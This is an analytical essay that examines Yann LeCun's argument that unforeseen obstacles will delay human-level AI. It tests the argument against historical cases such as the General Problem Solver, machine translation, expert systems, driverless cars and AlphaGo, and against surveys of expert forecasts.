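# Unforeseen obstacles on the road to human-level AI after machines learn world models

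## The claim, its terms and its premises

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He was also chief AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta, for years. Since at least 2018, he has argued that researchers working toward human-level AI can see only the next problem they will have to solve. An unknown number of others will follow, so he expects human-level AI to take longer than the problems known today suggest.

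The best-known version comes from the August 2019 *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman asked LeCun what it would take to build the artificial companion in the film *Her*. LeCun replied that he could name the first two obstacles but did not know how many came after them. He compared the obstacles to a mountain range where climbers see the nearest peak but "we don't know if there are 50 mountains behind it or not". He thought this might explain why AI researchers had so often been too optimistic. His example was the General Problem Solver, an early program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved useless for most real problems because the search it required grows exponentially.

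The metaphor is older than that interview. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, used it in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers. He credited the image to "my friend Yann LeCun". In his version, researchers climb a hill, pleased with their progress, and start to see a series of other hills as they near the top. Bengio said that researchers did not see the limits of the systems they were building while they were still finding out how to train deeper networks, because they were busy working out how to go up a few more steps. He concluded that nobody can tell how many more breakthroughs human-level intelligence will take. When Ford pressed him for a date, he refused to give one, beyond ruling out the next few years.

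In Bengio's version, the climber sees the next hills before finishing the present one, whereas in LeCun's 2019 version the peak hides whatever is behind it. If Bengio is right, researchers who are close to solving the present problem should already be able to name some of the next obstacles.

### The first mountain

LeCun called the first peak "self-supervised learning" and explained it as getting machines to learn models of the world by observation, as babies and young animals do. This description doesn't distinguish the training method from the world models he hopes it will produce. The example of learning to drive on a cliff road shows the difference.

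A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. A learner driver beside a cliff uses one to predict that turning the wheel to the right will send the car over the edge, so she does not need to try it. LeCun said in 2019 that most people learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours without an accident because they can draw on what they have known about falling objects since they were eight or nine months old. A year earlier, in an interview with Ford, he had said that a car that learned by trial, error and reward, using the reinforcement learning methods of the time, would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it worked out how not to.

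In symbols, a world model is a function *f* that takes the state *s* at time *t* and an action *a* and returns a prediction of the next state:

*s*(*t*+1) ≈ *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

A machine can plan with such a function. It takes a candidate sequence of actions, applies *f* once for each action, scores the predicted states with a cost function, and tries other sequences until it finds one with a low cost. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The driver does a quick version of this when she imagines the turn, imagines the fall and keeps the wheel straight. Her model has to predict the other cars, but it can leave out a great deal else, such as the leaves on the roadside trees.

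*Self-supervised learning* means training a system to predict missing or future parts of its data, without human labels. For example, engineers show the system a video of a road up to a certain moment, have it predict what comes next, and use the rest of the video to correct it. Training this way need not produce a world model in LeCun's sense. Language models are also self-supervised, since they learn by predicting hidden or upcoming words, but LeCun doubts that words alone can teach a machine how the physical world works. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he supports this doubt by comparing amounts of data. The text used to train a large language model comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and at roughly 20 megabytes a second, about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached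 the visual cortex, fifty times as much. Fridman fairly objected that language is already a highly compressed record of what people know, so a byte of text may carry far more information than a byte of vision. The comparison shows that children receive much more data than language models do, but not how much of it they need.

*Human-level AI* means AI as good as humans in every domain where humans are good. A machine that drove as well as a person would not qualify unless it could also clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn in one go, and do everything else people do well. LeCun prefers this phrase to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because he thinks human intelligence is nothing like general. His argument starts with the million or so nerve fibres that leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs,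 and the number of functions that sort those inputs into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. (In conversation, LeCun gave 2^1,000,000 for both.) A human visual system can compute only a vanishingly small fraction of these functions. People seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to do. A machine could therefore reach human-level AI, as LeCun uses the term, and still be very specialized by any absolute measure.

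LeCun never named the second of the two obstacles he announced in 2019. After the passage about babies, he turned to the other parts an autonomous machine needs: an objective, and a module that finds actions to serve it. He then listed three ways to be stupid. An agent can have a wrong model of the world, it can have an objective that does not match what it wants to achieve, or it can have both right and still fail to find a course of action. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that the big question about reasoning is how to make it compatible with gradient-based learning, which trains a system through many small corrections that each reduce the error. O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun* page also lists his September 2016 essay "Obstacles to progress in AI", with reasoning, attention and episodic memory named alongside predictive learning. Reasoning and planning are therefore the most likely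 candidates for the second obstacle. The guess matters little here, because an obstacle that LeCun could count in 2019 was not one of the hidden ones.

### From "we don't know" to "very likely"

For some years LeCun gave no date more exact than "decades". Castellanos's *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (2017) reported that view in the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presented his design for an intelligent agent, which has six modules with a world model at the centre. It described training world models as arguably the main challenge for real progress in AI over the next decades.

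By March 2024, LeCun was citing unforeseen problems as his reason for expecting a long wait for AGI. Asked why it was not coming soon, he said a complete system would have to learn from video how the world works, remember a great deal, reason and plan, with all of these abilities working together. It would also need to plan hierarchically and reconfigure itself for the situation at hand. He expected this to take at least a decade and probably much more because, he said, there are many problems "we're not seeing right now", which may or may not have easy solutions.

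In December 2025 he gave two estimates. His most optimistic was that machines would come close to human intelligence, or perhaps to a dog's, in 5 to 10 years. But he thought it very likely that an unforeseen obstacle would turn up, in which case he estimated 20 years or more.

The three statements make slightly different claims. In 2019 LeCun said he didn't know what lay behind the first mountains. There might be 50 more, "or not", so even a reader who believed there were none could have agreed. In 2024 he asserted that many unseen problems exist. In 2025 he gave a rough probability of meeting at least one, and roughly estimated that this would add ten years or more to the best case. The two later claims need evidence, whereas the 2019 admission of ignorance did not.

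LeCun's 2024 answer also supports the argument less than it seems to. Most of the obstacles it lists are problems he could already describe, and he said several of them would take quite a while. He did not say how much of the "at least a decade" comes from these problems and how much from unseen ones. His 2025 answer is clearer because it gives one figure without a hidden obstacle and another with one, but it switches between human-level and dog-level intelligence within a single sentence. LeCun regards reaching dog level as the hardest part, but it is still an easier goal than reaching human level, which may partly explain why his lower figure fell from ten years to five in 21 months.

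LeCun still holds that human-level AI will certainly come. When Fridman asked him in 2019 whether neural networks can be made to reason, he said there was no question that they can, because the brain is a working example. He compared people who doubted neural networks to those in the nineteenth century who claimed to have proved heavier-than-air flight impossible, even though birds fly. Meta AI warned in 2022 that there were "no guarantees of success", but it was referring to a research programme, which could fail even if its goal is achievable.

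He also expects human-level AI to arrive gradually, not through a single discovery. He thinks systems will first be about as clever as a cat or a parrot, and people will improve them from there. In 2019 he guessed that the first human-level systems would be like a four-year-old. Gradual arrival makes the argument harder to test than the mountain picture suggests. It is clear whether a climber has crossed a ridge, but an AI system can keep improving in many respects, and selling well, while it still lacks one ability it needs to reach human level.

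### The argument in four premises

LeCun gives his argument in pictures and asides. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Past progress in AI revealed problems nobody had planned for.
2. There are standing reasons why this happens.
3. It will happen again after machines have learned world models.
4. Such problems delay the arrival of human-level AI and do not merely make its date less certain.

The conclusion is that human-level AI will arrive later than one would estimate by adding up the time needed to solve the known problems.

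Premise 1 is a claim about history, and its second half is harder to establish. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that for 12 or 15 years he had been hearing people say AGI was just around the corner, and that they had been systematically wrong. Even if he is right, the failed forecasts alone don't show that unplanned problems caused the delay. The forecasters may have known which problem stood in the way and misjudged its size, or they may have meant something else by AGI.

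The argument needs its second premise because a run of bad surprises could be bad luck. Two mechanisms could explain the run instead. *Masking* occurs when one failure prevents anyone from observing a later failure until somebody repairs the first. Bengio's account of deep networks is an example, since nobody could study the limits of a trained deep network before there was a way to train one. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects have. Masking bears more directly on hidden mountains because it limits what a forecaster can see, whereas the planning fallacy affects how she uses what she already knows. *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, an essay on the psychologist Gary Marcus's site by someone who has studied many proposed designs for general intelligence, including LeCun's, makes a similar observation. It reports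 that the designers always believe they have grasped the right architecture, and that there always turns out to be much more to do.

One can accept both of these premises and reject the third. If human-level AI is certain to come, as LeCun believes, then some major problem must be the last, and it might be world models. He more or less conceded this possibility with his "or not". Premise 3 would be more plausible if there were a specific reason to think that a machine with a good world model will run into trouble that nobody can detect in machines without one.

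Premise 4 moves the argument from the existence of problems to dates. In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Not knowing what lies ahead might widen that distribution in both directions, and the field has had good surprises as well as bad ones. In the interview where he described the hills, Bengio listed advances in speech recognition around 2010, computer vision around 2012, and translation in 2014 and 2015, along with the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, and said that nobody had really expected them. LeCun's favourite example is an obstacle that everyone had foreseen but that was not there. The textbooks of his youth wrongly warned against networks with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Counting only the bad surprises will make premise 4 look stronger than it is.

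Adding ten years to a forecast for hidden problems can also count the same delay twice. Some forecasters take the *outside view*, which means they forecast from the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. If hidden problems made the earlier projects in that record run late, the forecast already includes the delay. LeCun's conclusion is therefore a much stronger objection to forecasts made by adding up visible problems than to outside-view forecasts.

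### Four ways to miss a date

When human-level AI fails to appear on time, at least four different things may have happened, and only one of them supports LeCun.

| What the forecaster faces | Did she name the problem in advance? | Where the forecast went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known open problem | Yes | Nowhere yet; the solution is missing and she has allowed for that |
| Underestimated problem | Yes | She thought it much smaller than it was |
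| Unforeseen obstacle | No | It was not on her list at all |
| Changed definition of the goal | Does not matter | The finishing line moved |

A *known open problem* is one that somebody has identified but nobody has solved. The standard example is learned hierarchical planning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates it with making a sandwich, which includes getting some bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat and stopping if it gets up. A planner has to work at all of these levels at once. If hierarchical planning holds up the field for another fifteen years, LeCun will have been right about the wait, but the delay won't be evidence of unforeseen obstacles, because he has named this problem repeatedly. The same is true of the parts of his own design that Meta AI described in 2022 as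 still to be defined, including how to train the module that predicts future discomfort and how to build the one that sets up all the others for a given task. In an interview with ZDNET, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared his paper on the design to explaining the basic principles of rockets without yet being able to give the details of how to build one.

An *underestimated problem* is one that somebody identified in advance but that proved much larger than expected. An *unforeseen obstacle* is a problem that must be solved to reach the goal but that the forecaster had not identified when making the forecast. The last row of the table describes a change to the goal rather than the discovery of an obstacle, and the world may still have gone exactly as predicted. For example, somebody who forecast human-level AI for a certain year might change the goal by announcing success because a model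 has reached a certain *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A critic might also change the goal by adding a new requirement after the old ones have been met.

The long delays in self-driving cars show how easily people mistake an underestimated obstacle for an unforeseen one. Engineers knew that unusual situations on the road would be hard, and they designed their systems accordingly. LeCun said in 2019 that Waymo's cars were the closest to real autonomy. They drove in a small part of Phoenix with wide roads and good weather, carried sensors too expensive for a consumer car, and relied on a full three-dimensional map of their surroundings, while engineers handled the corner cases by hand. In 2024 he still counted fully autonomous cars among the things AI could not deliver. A company that knew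 about rare situations and still promised driverless cars everywhere within a few years had underestimated the problem, though the same problem was unforeseen for an investor who had seen a smooth demonstration and never thought about such situations.

In machine translation, a few experts saw an obstacle that most of their colleagues missed. In 1960, when many in the field expected fully automatic translation before long, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. In an appendix he considered a child who finds his toy box, and the sentence "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that the pen is a playpen because she knows how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need this sort of general knowledge about the world, and he thought the idea of supplying it absurd.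 LeCun made a closely related point to Fridman in 2019, using the example of a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. The need for background knowledge was thus a known open problem to Bar-Hillel in 1960, but an unforeseen obstacle to colleagues who expected better grammars and bigger dictionaries to be enough. He was right that the obstacle existed but wrong to think it could never be overcome, since language models now handle sentences of this kind routinely.

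"Unforeseen" means unforeseen by someone at some date, and video prediction shows how much the date matters. A language model can easily express uncertainty because it gives a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 words in its vocabulary. The next frame of a film has no such list of candidates. If a speaker might turn his head left or right, a network trained to minimize its average squared error does best by predicting a blur of all the possible positions, which is useless for planning. LeCun explained this in August 2019 and added that self-supervised learning from images and video was progressing quickly. In March 2024 he told Fridman that he and his colleagues had been trying for about ten years to learn from video by predicting it, with several kinds of network, and that the attempt had been "a complete failure". He was referring to learning representations that a machine can use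 for recognition and planning, not to producing clips that look good. By then he had moved to systems that predict an abstract summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself.

On that record, LeCun knew in 2019 that handling uncertainty in video was an open problem, though he may have somewhat underestimated it. The obstacle was unforeseen for anyone who saw self-supervised learning succeed with text in those years and assumed it would work the same way with video. Whether it was also unforeseen when the work began, around 2014, depends on what LeCun expected then, and establishing that would require something he wrote at the time.

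Bar-Hillel's appendix is better evidence of what people foresaw than later recollections are, because he published it in 1960. LeCun told Fridman that he had considered building intelligence by programming it a non-starter since he was a student, and that he knew at the time that the people announcing AGI were wrong. Both may well be true. But almost everyone remembers having had doubts about a project that failed, and an obstacle recalled as obvious may be one that nobody foresaw.

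Even a dated list can mislead if its entries are too broad. LeCun's 2016 essay named "reasoning" as something that needs a breakthrough, and he could claim to have foreseen almost any difficulty of the next twenty years by putting it under that heading. But if an entry had to describe the exact technical failure, nearly every difficulty would count as unforeseen. A workable standard between these extremes is that a forecaster has identified a problem if a researcher at the time would have known from her description what to work on. The blurred video frames of 2019 meet that standard, but "reasoning" by itself does not.

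## What earlier advances in AI revealed

Testing premise 1 on an earlier advance requires a dated forecast, the problem that kept it from coming true, and something written beforehand that shows whether anyone had described that problem. LeCun's own example, the General Problem Solver (GPS), is a good first case because its makers wrote a great deal and dated their predictions.

### The General Problem Solver

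Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built GPS, the General Problem Solver, in the late 1950s to study how people solve problems. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If something stood in the way of the operation, removing it became a new goal. GPS proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. According to Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *GPS*, some people in AI expected the program to bring in a new era of intelligent machines.

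The problem was the number of paths the program might have to search. If there are *b* choices at each step and the solution is *d* steps long, there are *b*^*d* possible paths. Ten choices over ten steps make 10 billion paths. A computer checking a thousand paths a second, which is generous for the 1950s, would need 116 days to check them all, and two more steps would raise that to 32 years. Newell and Simon used heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising choices. If a heuristic discards seven choices in ten, ten steps give 3^10, or 59,049 paths, which take a minute to check. But 20 steps give 3.5 billion paths, which take 40 days. A program's success on a short puzzle is therefore weak evidence that it can solve a long one.

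Simon and Newell's famous forecasts came from a 1957 lecture to operations researchers, as Simon (1998) confirmed in a letter. One forecast, quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. In the lecture, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they also expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds.

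It took 40 years of work on computer chess before Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For many planning and scheduling problems, computer scientists still know no method that avoids exponential growth in worst-case computing time, so they work around it.

LeCun told Fridman that exponential growth is the first thing one realizes about GPS, and its designers had realized it too. Claude Shannon had estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess. Bitsavers, an archive of computing documents, lists Newell, Shaw and Simon's "Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity" under September 1958. The archive's copy of *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is dated 30 December of that year. GPS's designers believed that heuristics would keep the exponential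 growth under control, so this report classes exponential search as an underestimated problem.

Some people remember doubting the chess forecast at the time. One, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, says he laughed because he knew too much about chess. But he dates the speech to 1956, a year too early, so his memory of it may not be perfect.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that turned more than sixty Russian sentences into English. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had 250 vocabulary items and six rules. It settled ambiguities by looking for fixed clues. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose between them by the ending. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said translation by computer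 in important fields might be a reality in "five, perhaps three, years". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

Three years before the demonstration, Bar-Hillel warned in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951) that machines had no workable way to choose between the meanings of a word, and concluded that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. His arithmetic resembles that of GPS. If each word in a 25-word German sentence has two English equivalents, there are 2^25, or more than 33 million, candidate translations. He thought a human editor could easily pick the right one, because a study by Abraham Kaplan had found that two neighbouring words on each side remove most of the ambiguity. A machine would need either statistics on how often words occur together or a "learning" organ, then still rudimentary,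 and recognizable versions of both eventually worked.

Dostert almost certainly knew that ambiguity was an open problem, because he had attended the first conference on machine translation, which Bar-Hillel convened in 1952. But he underestimated how hard the problem was.

Bar-Hillel himself took longer to notice a harder problem behind it. Readers can't resolve some ambiguities from any amount of neighbouring text unless they also know things about the world, such as the size of a toy box. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he found it amazing that nobody had made this argument about machine translation before. Colleagues usually answered that the machine could simply be given the knowledge. He replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough, because people do not store most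 of what they know. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. The machine would have to make such inferences for itself, and nobody had seriously proposed how it could.

This is the closest early parallel to one of LeCun's hidden mountains. Bar-Hillel had surveyed the field since 1951, and he saw the second problem only after years of work on the first. However, the only evidence that the point was new is his own statement, which he limited to translation. He assumed that people had made the point many times in other contexts.

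In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) also offered an explanation for his colleagues' optimism. He observed that researchers had solved many problems quickly, but that these were the simplest ones. People who have done 80 percent of a job expect the remaining 20 percent to take a quarter of the effort so far, when it may take many times as much. He called this mistake the "80% fallacy", and it is related to what later writers call the first-step fallacy. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, put more of the blame on overzealous promoters and the wishful thinking of potential users.

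The American agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess it, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), described early results on simple or selected text as "deceptively encouraging". It printed recent output from four systems beside output from 1954, which was more readable. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team had needed human editors to produce anything useful, and the edited translations cost more than ordinary ones and took slightly longer. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than people reading human translations. The committee also quoted a 1964 paper in which Victor Yngve of MIT wrote that the field had come up against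 a "semantic barrier". He now thought a machine would have to understand what it was translating.

Machine translation of general text became good enough for everyday use about sixty years after the demonstration, but the delay is a poor measure of the obstacle's size because some of it came from a decision not to fund the work. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. The committee had found no shortage of human translators and said that a pressing need might have changed its attitude. Prószéky explains in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that the recovery began in the 1990s, when large collections of text became available.

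### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules and chains them together to reach a conclusion. Its builders gave up the broad scope of the General Problem Solver (GPS) and supplied detailed knowledge of a single field. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 blind comparison, outside specialists rated its choices for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty. At the Digital Equipment Corporation, XCON worked out which components each computer order needed and saved the company millions of dollars a year.

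These successes led to much larger plans. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. American and European companies spent heavily on expert systems. By the end of the decade the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these systems had collapsed, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its wider aims.

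Expert systems failed badly just outside the area their rules covered, and they had no way to detect when a case fell outside it. In 1984, John McCarthy wrote that the expert system MYCIN would treat a case of cholera with two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease first.

McCarthy had been expecting trouble of this kind for a quarter of a century. In his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense", he proposed writing everyday knowledge in formal logic so that a program could draw conclusions from it. Researchers who read the paper knew what to work on, and some did. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to have people enter common knowledge by hand into a database called Cyc, which was more or less the encyclopedia Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Decades of this work did not give machines general common sense, which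 was another problem that researchers had underestimated. Programs acquired broad everyday knowledge only when language models learned it from text, roughly 35 years after the boom.

The work of keeping the rules up to date is a better candidate for an unforeseen obstacle. Digital's engineers had to rewrite a large share of XCON's rules every year as the company's products changed. Still, anyone who had maintained a large program might have guessed this would happen.

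### Driverless cars

In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered less than eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won. In 2007 six finished an urban course on a disused air base, where they had to follow traffic rules and give way to other cars. In less than four years, a problem that had looked hopeless appeared to be almost solved.

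Company leaders then forecast that driverless cars would arrive within a few years. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in about four and a half years, and that his team was determined he would never need one. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

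How late these forecasts were depends on what they promised. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That took eight years instead of the five Brin had predicted, which is not a terrible error for a new technology. Musk's million robotaxis did not appear in 2020 or for years afterwards. In late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities. But the companies still open one limited service area at a time, remote staff help cars that get stuck, and no car on sale can drive itself everywhere a person could.

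The 2007 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, though the organizers knew that real streets have both. Engineers also knew from Moravec's paradox that skills people find effortless, such as noticing a child between parked cars, can be the hardest to give a machine. But they misjudged the number of unusual situations and the reliability that passengers and regulators would demand. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

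Such sequences of events seem better counted as one very large underestimated problem for driverless cars than as thousands of unforeseen obstacles, because engineers knew what to do about rare situations. They drove more miles, recorded the failures and rehearsed odd cases in simulation.

### Obstacles that gave way early

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games. The method that worked in chess, looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, did badly in Go because nobody could write a good scoring rule. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed another ten years.

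Less than two years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. One neural network proposed a few promising moves, so the program had fewer choices to consider at each step. Another estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to look as many steps ahead. Experts had correctly identified the obstacle but greatly overestimated how long it would last.

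Protein structure prediction is a similar case, though the evidence about what people expected is weaker. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists wanted to predict from the chain. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has scored predictions against structures that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. Progress on the hardest proteins was slow for years. Then, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of more than 90 out of 100, which the organizers considered comparable with laboratory results. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said that this had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. He said so after the result was known, so hindsight may have affected his account of what people expected.

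In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would be able to beat Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). They were looking only two years ahead, but they also had a measured trend, which Simon and Newell did not have when they made their chess forecast in 1957.

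### The selection problem

These six cases are not a fair sample of AI's history, because people tell stories about failed forecasts but have nothing to tell about obstacles that never appeared. Memory of a single episode can be selective too, as with the ALPAC report. Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* notes that people remember the report mainly as a negative verdict on machine translation. Yet the committee's chairman, John Pierce, also recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on research in computational linguistics. Thirty years later, according to Hutchins, many people still repeated the "failure" of machine translation as an indisputable fact.

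Lists of bad forecasts make the bias worse. One version of Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned web page from 2026, collects dated claims by 23 people and reports that all but one aimed too early. That result comes almost entirely from how the list was compiled, because a deadline that passes unmet is by definition too early. Keenable acknowledges that the list is a curated sample and not a census, so it can show that some people are overconfident but not how common they are.

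The most systematic attempt to do better is Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala found that experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. They also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

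Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and their spread looked much like that of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala reasonably took this as a warning about current forecasts. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was too early, and none could yet have been shown to be too late. The failures are therefore not evidence that forecasters tend to be optimistic.

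The study is even less informative about unforeseen obstacles. Armstrong and Sotala recorded who made each prediction, when, and for what date, but not which problems the forecaster expected or which ones arose. They distinguished progress through steady work from progress that needs new insights, and complained that many forecasters assumed no new insights were necessary, though this was an impression from reading the database, not a count. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five cases closely and found that experts were generally overconfident, but the cases were selected for fame and so are not a fair sample.

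A fairer way to test forecasts is to choose the list of targets before anybody knows the results. Katja Grace did this in 2016 when she asked 352 AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. On this evidence, AI researchers did not generally expect milestones too soon.

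Although the score was even, milestones that looked close tended to come late, and several that looked a decade away came early. The researchers had expected nine of the milestones before 2023. By Alexander's dates, none of the nine arrived early, and five had not arrived at all, including folding laundry and beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. All six early arrivals were tasks that the researchers had predicted for 2026. This pattern is what one would expect if forecasters are poor at judging which problems are hard.

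Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time nine milestones came early and none late. Alexander rightly treats this as a dramatic failure to foresee progress, since eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90 percent range. But no milestone could have been late when he graded the forecasts in 2023, because the earliest forecast date was 2024. The grading could therefore find only early milestones, which is the opposite of the flaw in the list of failed forecasts. Neither survey recorded what had delayed the late milestones, so even this sample cannot show whether the obstacles were unforeseen or underestimated.

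### How many of the obstacles were unforeseen

Progress fell short of the forecasts in four of the six cases and exceeded them in the other two, Go and protein structure. Only one obstacle, the need for world knowledge in translation, seems to have been unforeseen. Bar-Hillel identified it after the 1954 demonstration and could find no earlier statement of it in his field. The other main obstacles (exponential search, ambiguity in translation, common sense in expert systems and rare situations in driving) were underestimated. Somebody had described each of them before the forecast failed, and in the case of GPS the forecasters had done so themselves.

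This count probably overstates how much people foresaw. Once a problem is known, a search of the older literature will usually find someone who mentioned it. That person's colleagues may never have read the warning, or may have had no reason to take it more seriously than the many others that proved unfounded.

Even so, premise 1 holds only in a weak form, in which "nobody had planned for" a problem means that nobody had allowed enough time for it. The history of AI has several good examples of this. It has only one fairly good example, among six hand-picked cases, of a problem that nobody had identified, which is not enough to establish a rule. Most of the delays came from known problems that were harder than researchers expected. The weak form still partly supports LeCun, because a forecaster who adds up the time needed for the known problems will predict too early a date if each of them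 takes longer than she thinks.

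## Why later problems stay hidden until earlier ones are solved

According to Premise 2, lasting causes lead AI projects into problems nobody planned for. Researchers have proposed at least five. A cause that only makes forecasters underestimate problems would explain most of the delays in AI's history, but not LeCun's hidden mountains. Those require a cause that would keep even a careful forecaster from foreseeing a problem.

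### Masking

Suppose a robot clears a dinner table in five stages. It finds a cup, reaches for it, grasps it, carries it to the dishwasher and sets it in the rack. If each of the first four stages succeeds half the time, the robot reaches the last stage in about 6 percent of its trials (0.5^4). Suppose also that it breaks one in ten of the cups it sets down. In a hundred trials it will set down about six cups, and the odds are slightly better than even that it will break none of them, in which case its engineers will have no reason to think anything is wrong with the last stage.

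Once each of the first four stages succeeds 95 percent of the time, the robot reaches the rack in 81 percent of trials and breaks about eight cups per hundred trials. It is no clumsier with the rack than before, but it now gets there often enough for people to notice the fault.

Even engineers who noticed an early breakage would have been right to ignore it. With the other stages at 50 percent, perfecting the last one would raise the robot's overall success rate only from 5.6 to 6.3 percent, while improving the grasp alone to 95 percent would nearly double it, to 10.7 percent. Masking therefore affects what engineers choose to work on as well as what they can observe.

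Engineers can test how a robot loads a dishwasher before it can reach the dishwasher on its own, by placing it there, handing it a cup, and watching it load the rack a hundred times. AI researchers do much the same when they give a planning program the true positions of objects instead of a camera's estimates. The rules of chess are already a perfect world model, so researchers could study planning in chess for decades before anyone knew how to learn such a model.

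The arithmetic also assumes that the robot gets only one attempt at each stage. If it can try each stage up to three times, a stage that works half the time succeeds 87.5 percent of the time, and the robot reaches the rack in 59 percent of trials. LeCun (2024) made the same assumption about language models in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, which gave the probability that a model's answer is correct as (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer and *e* is the chance that each token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. With an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct only 37 percent of the time. He concluded that such models were "doomed" without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that errors are never corrected, and newer models often correct their own.

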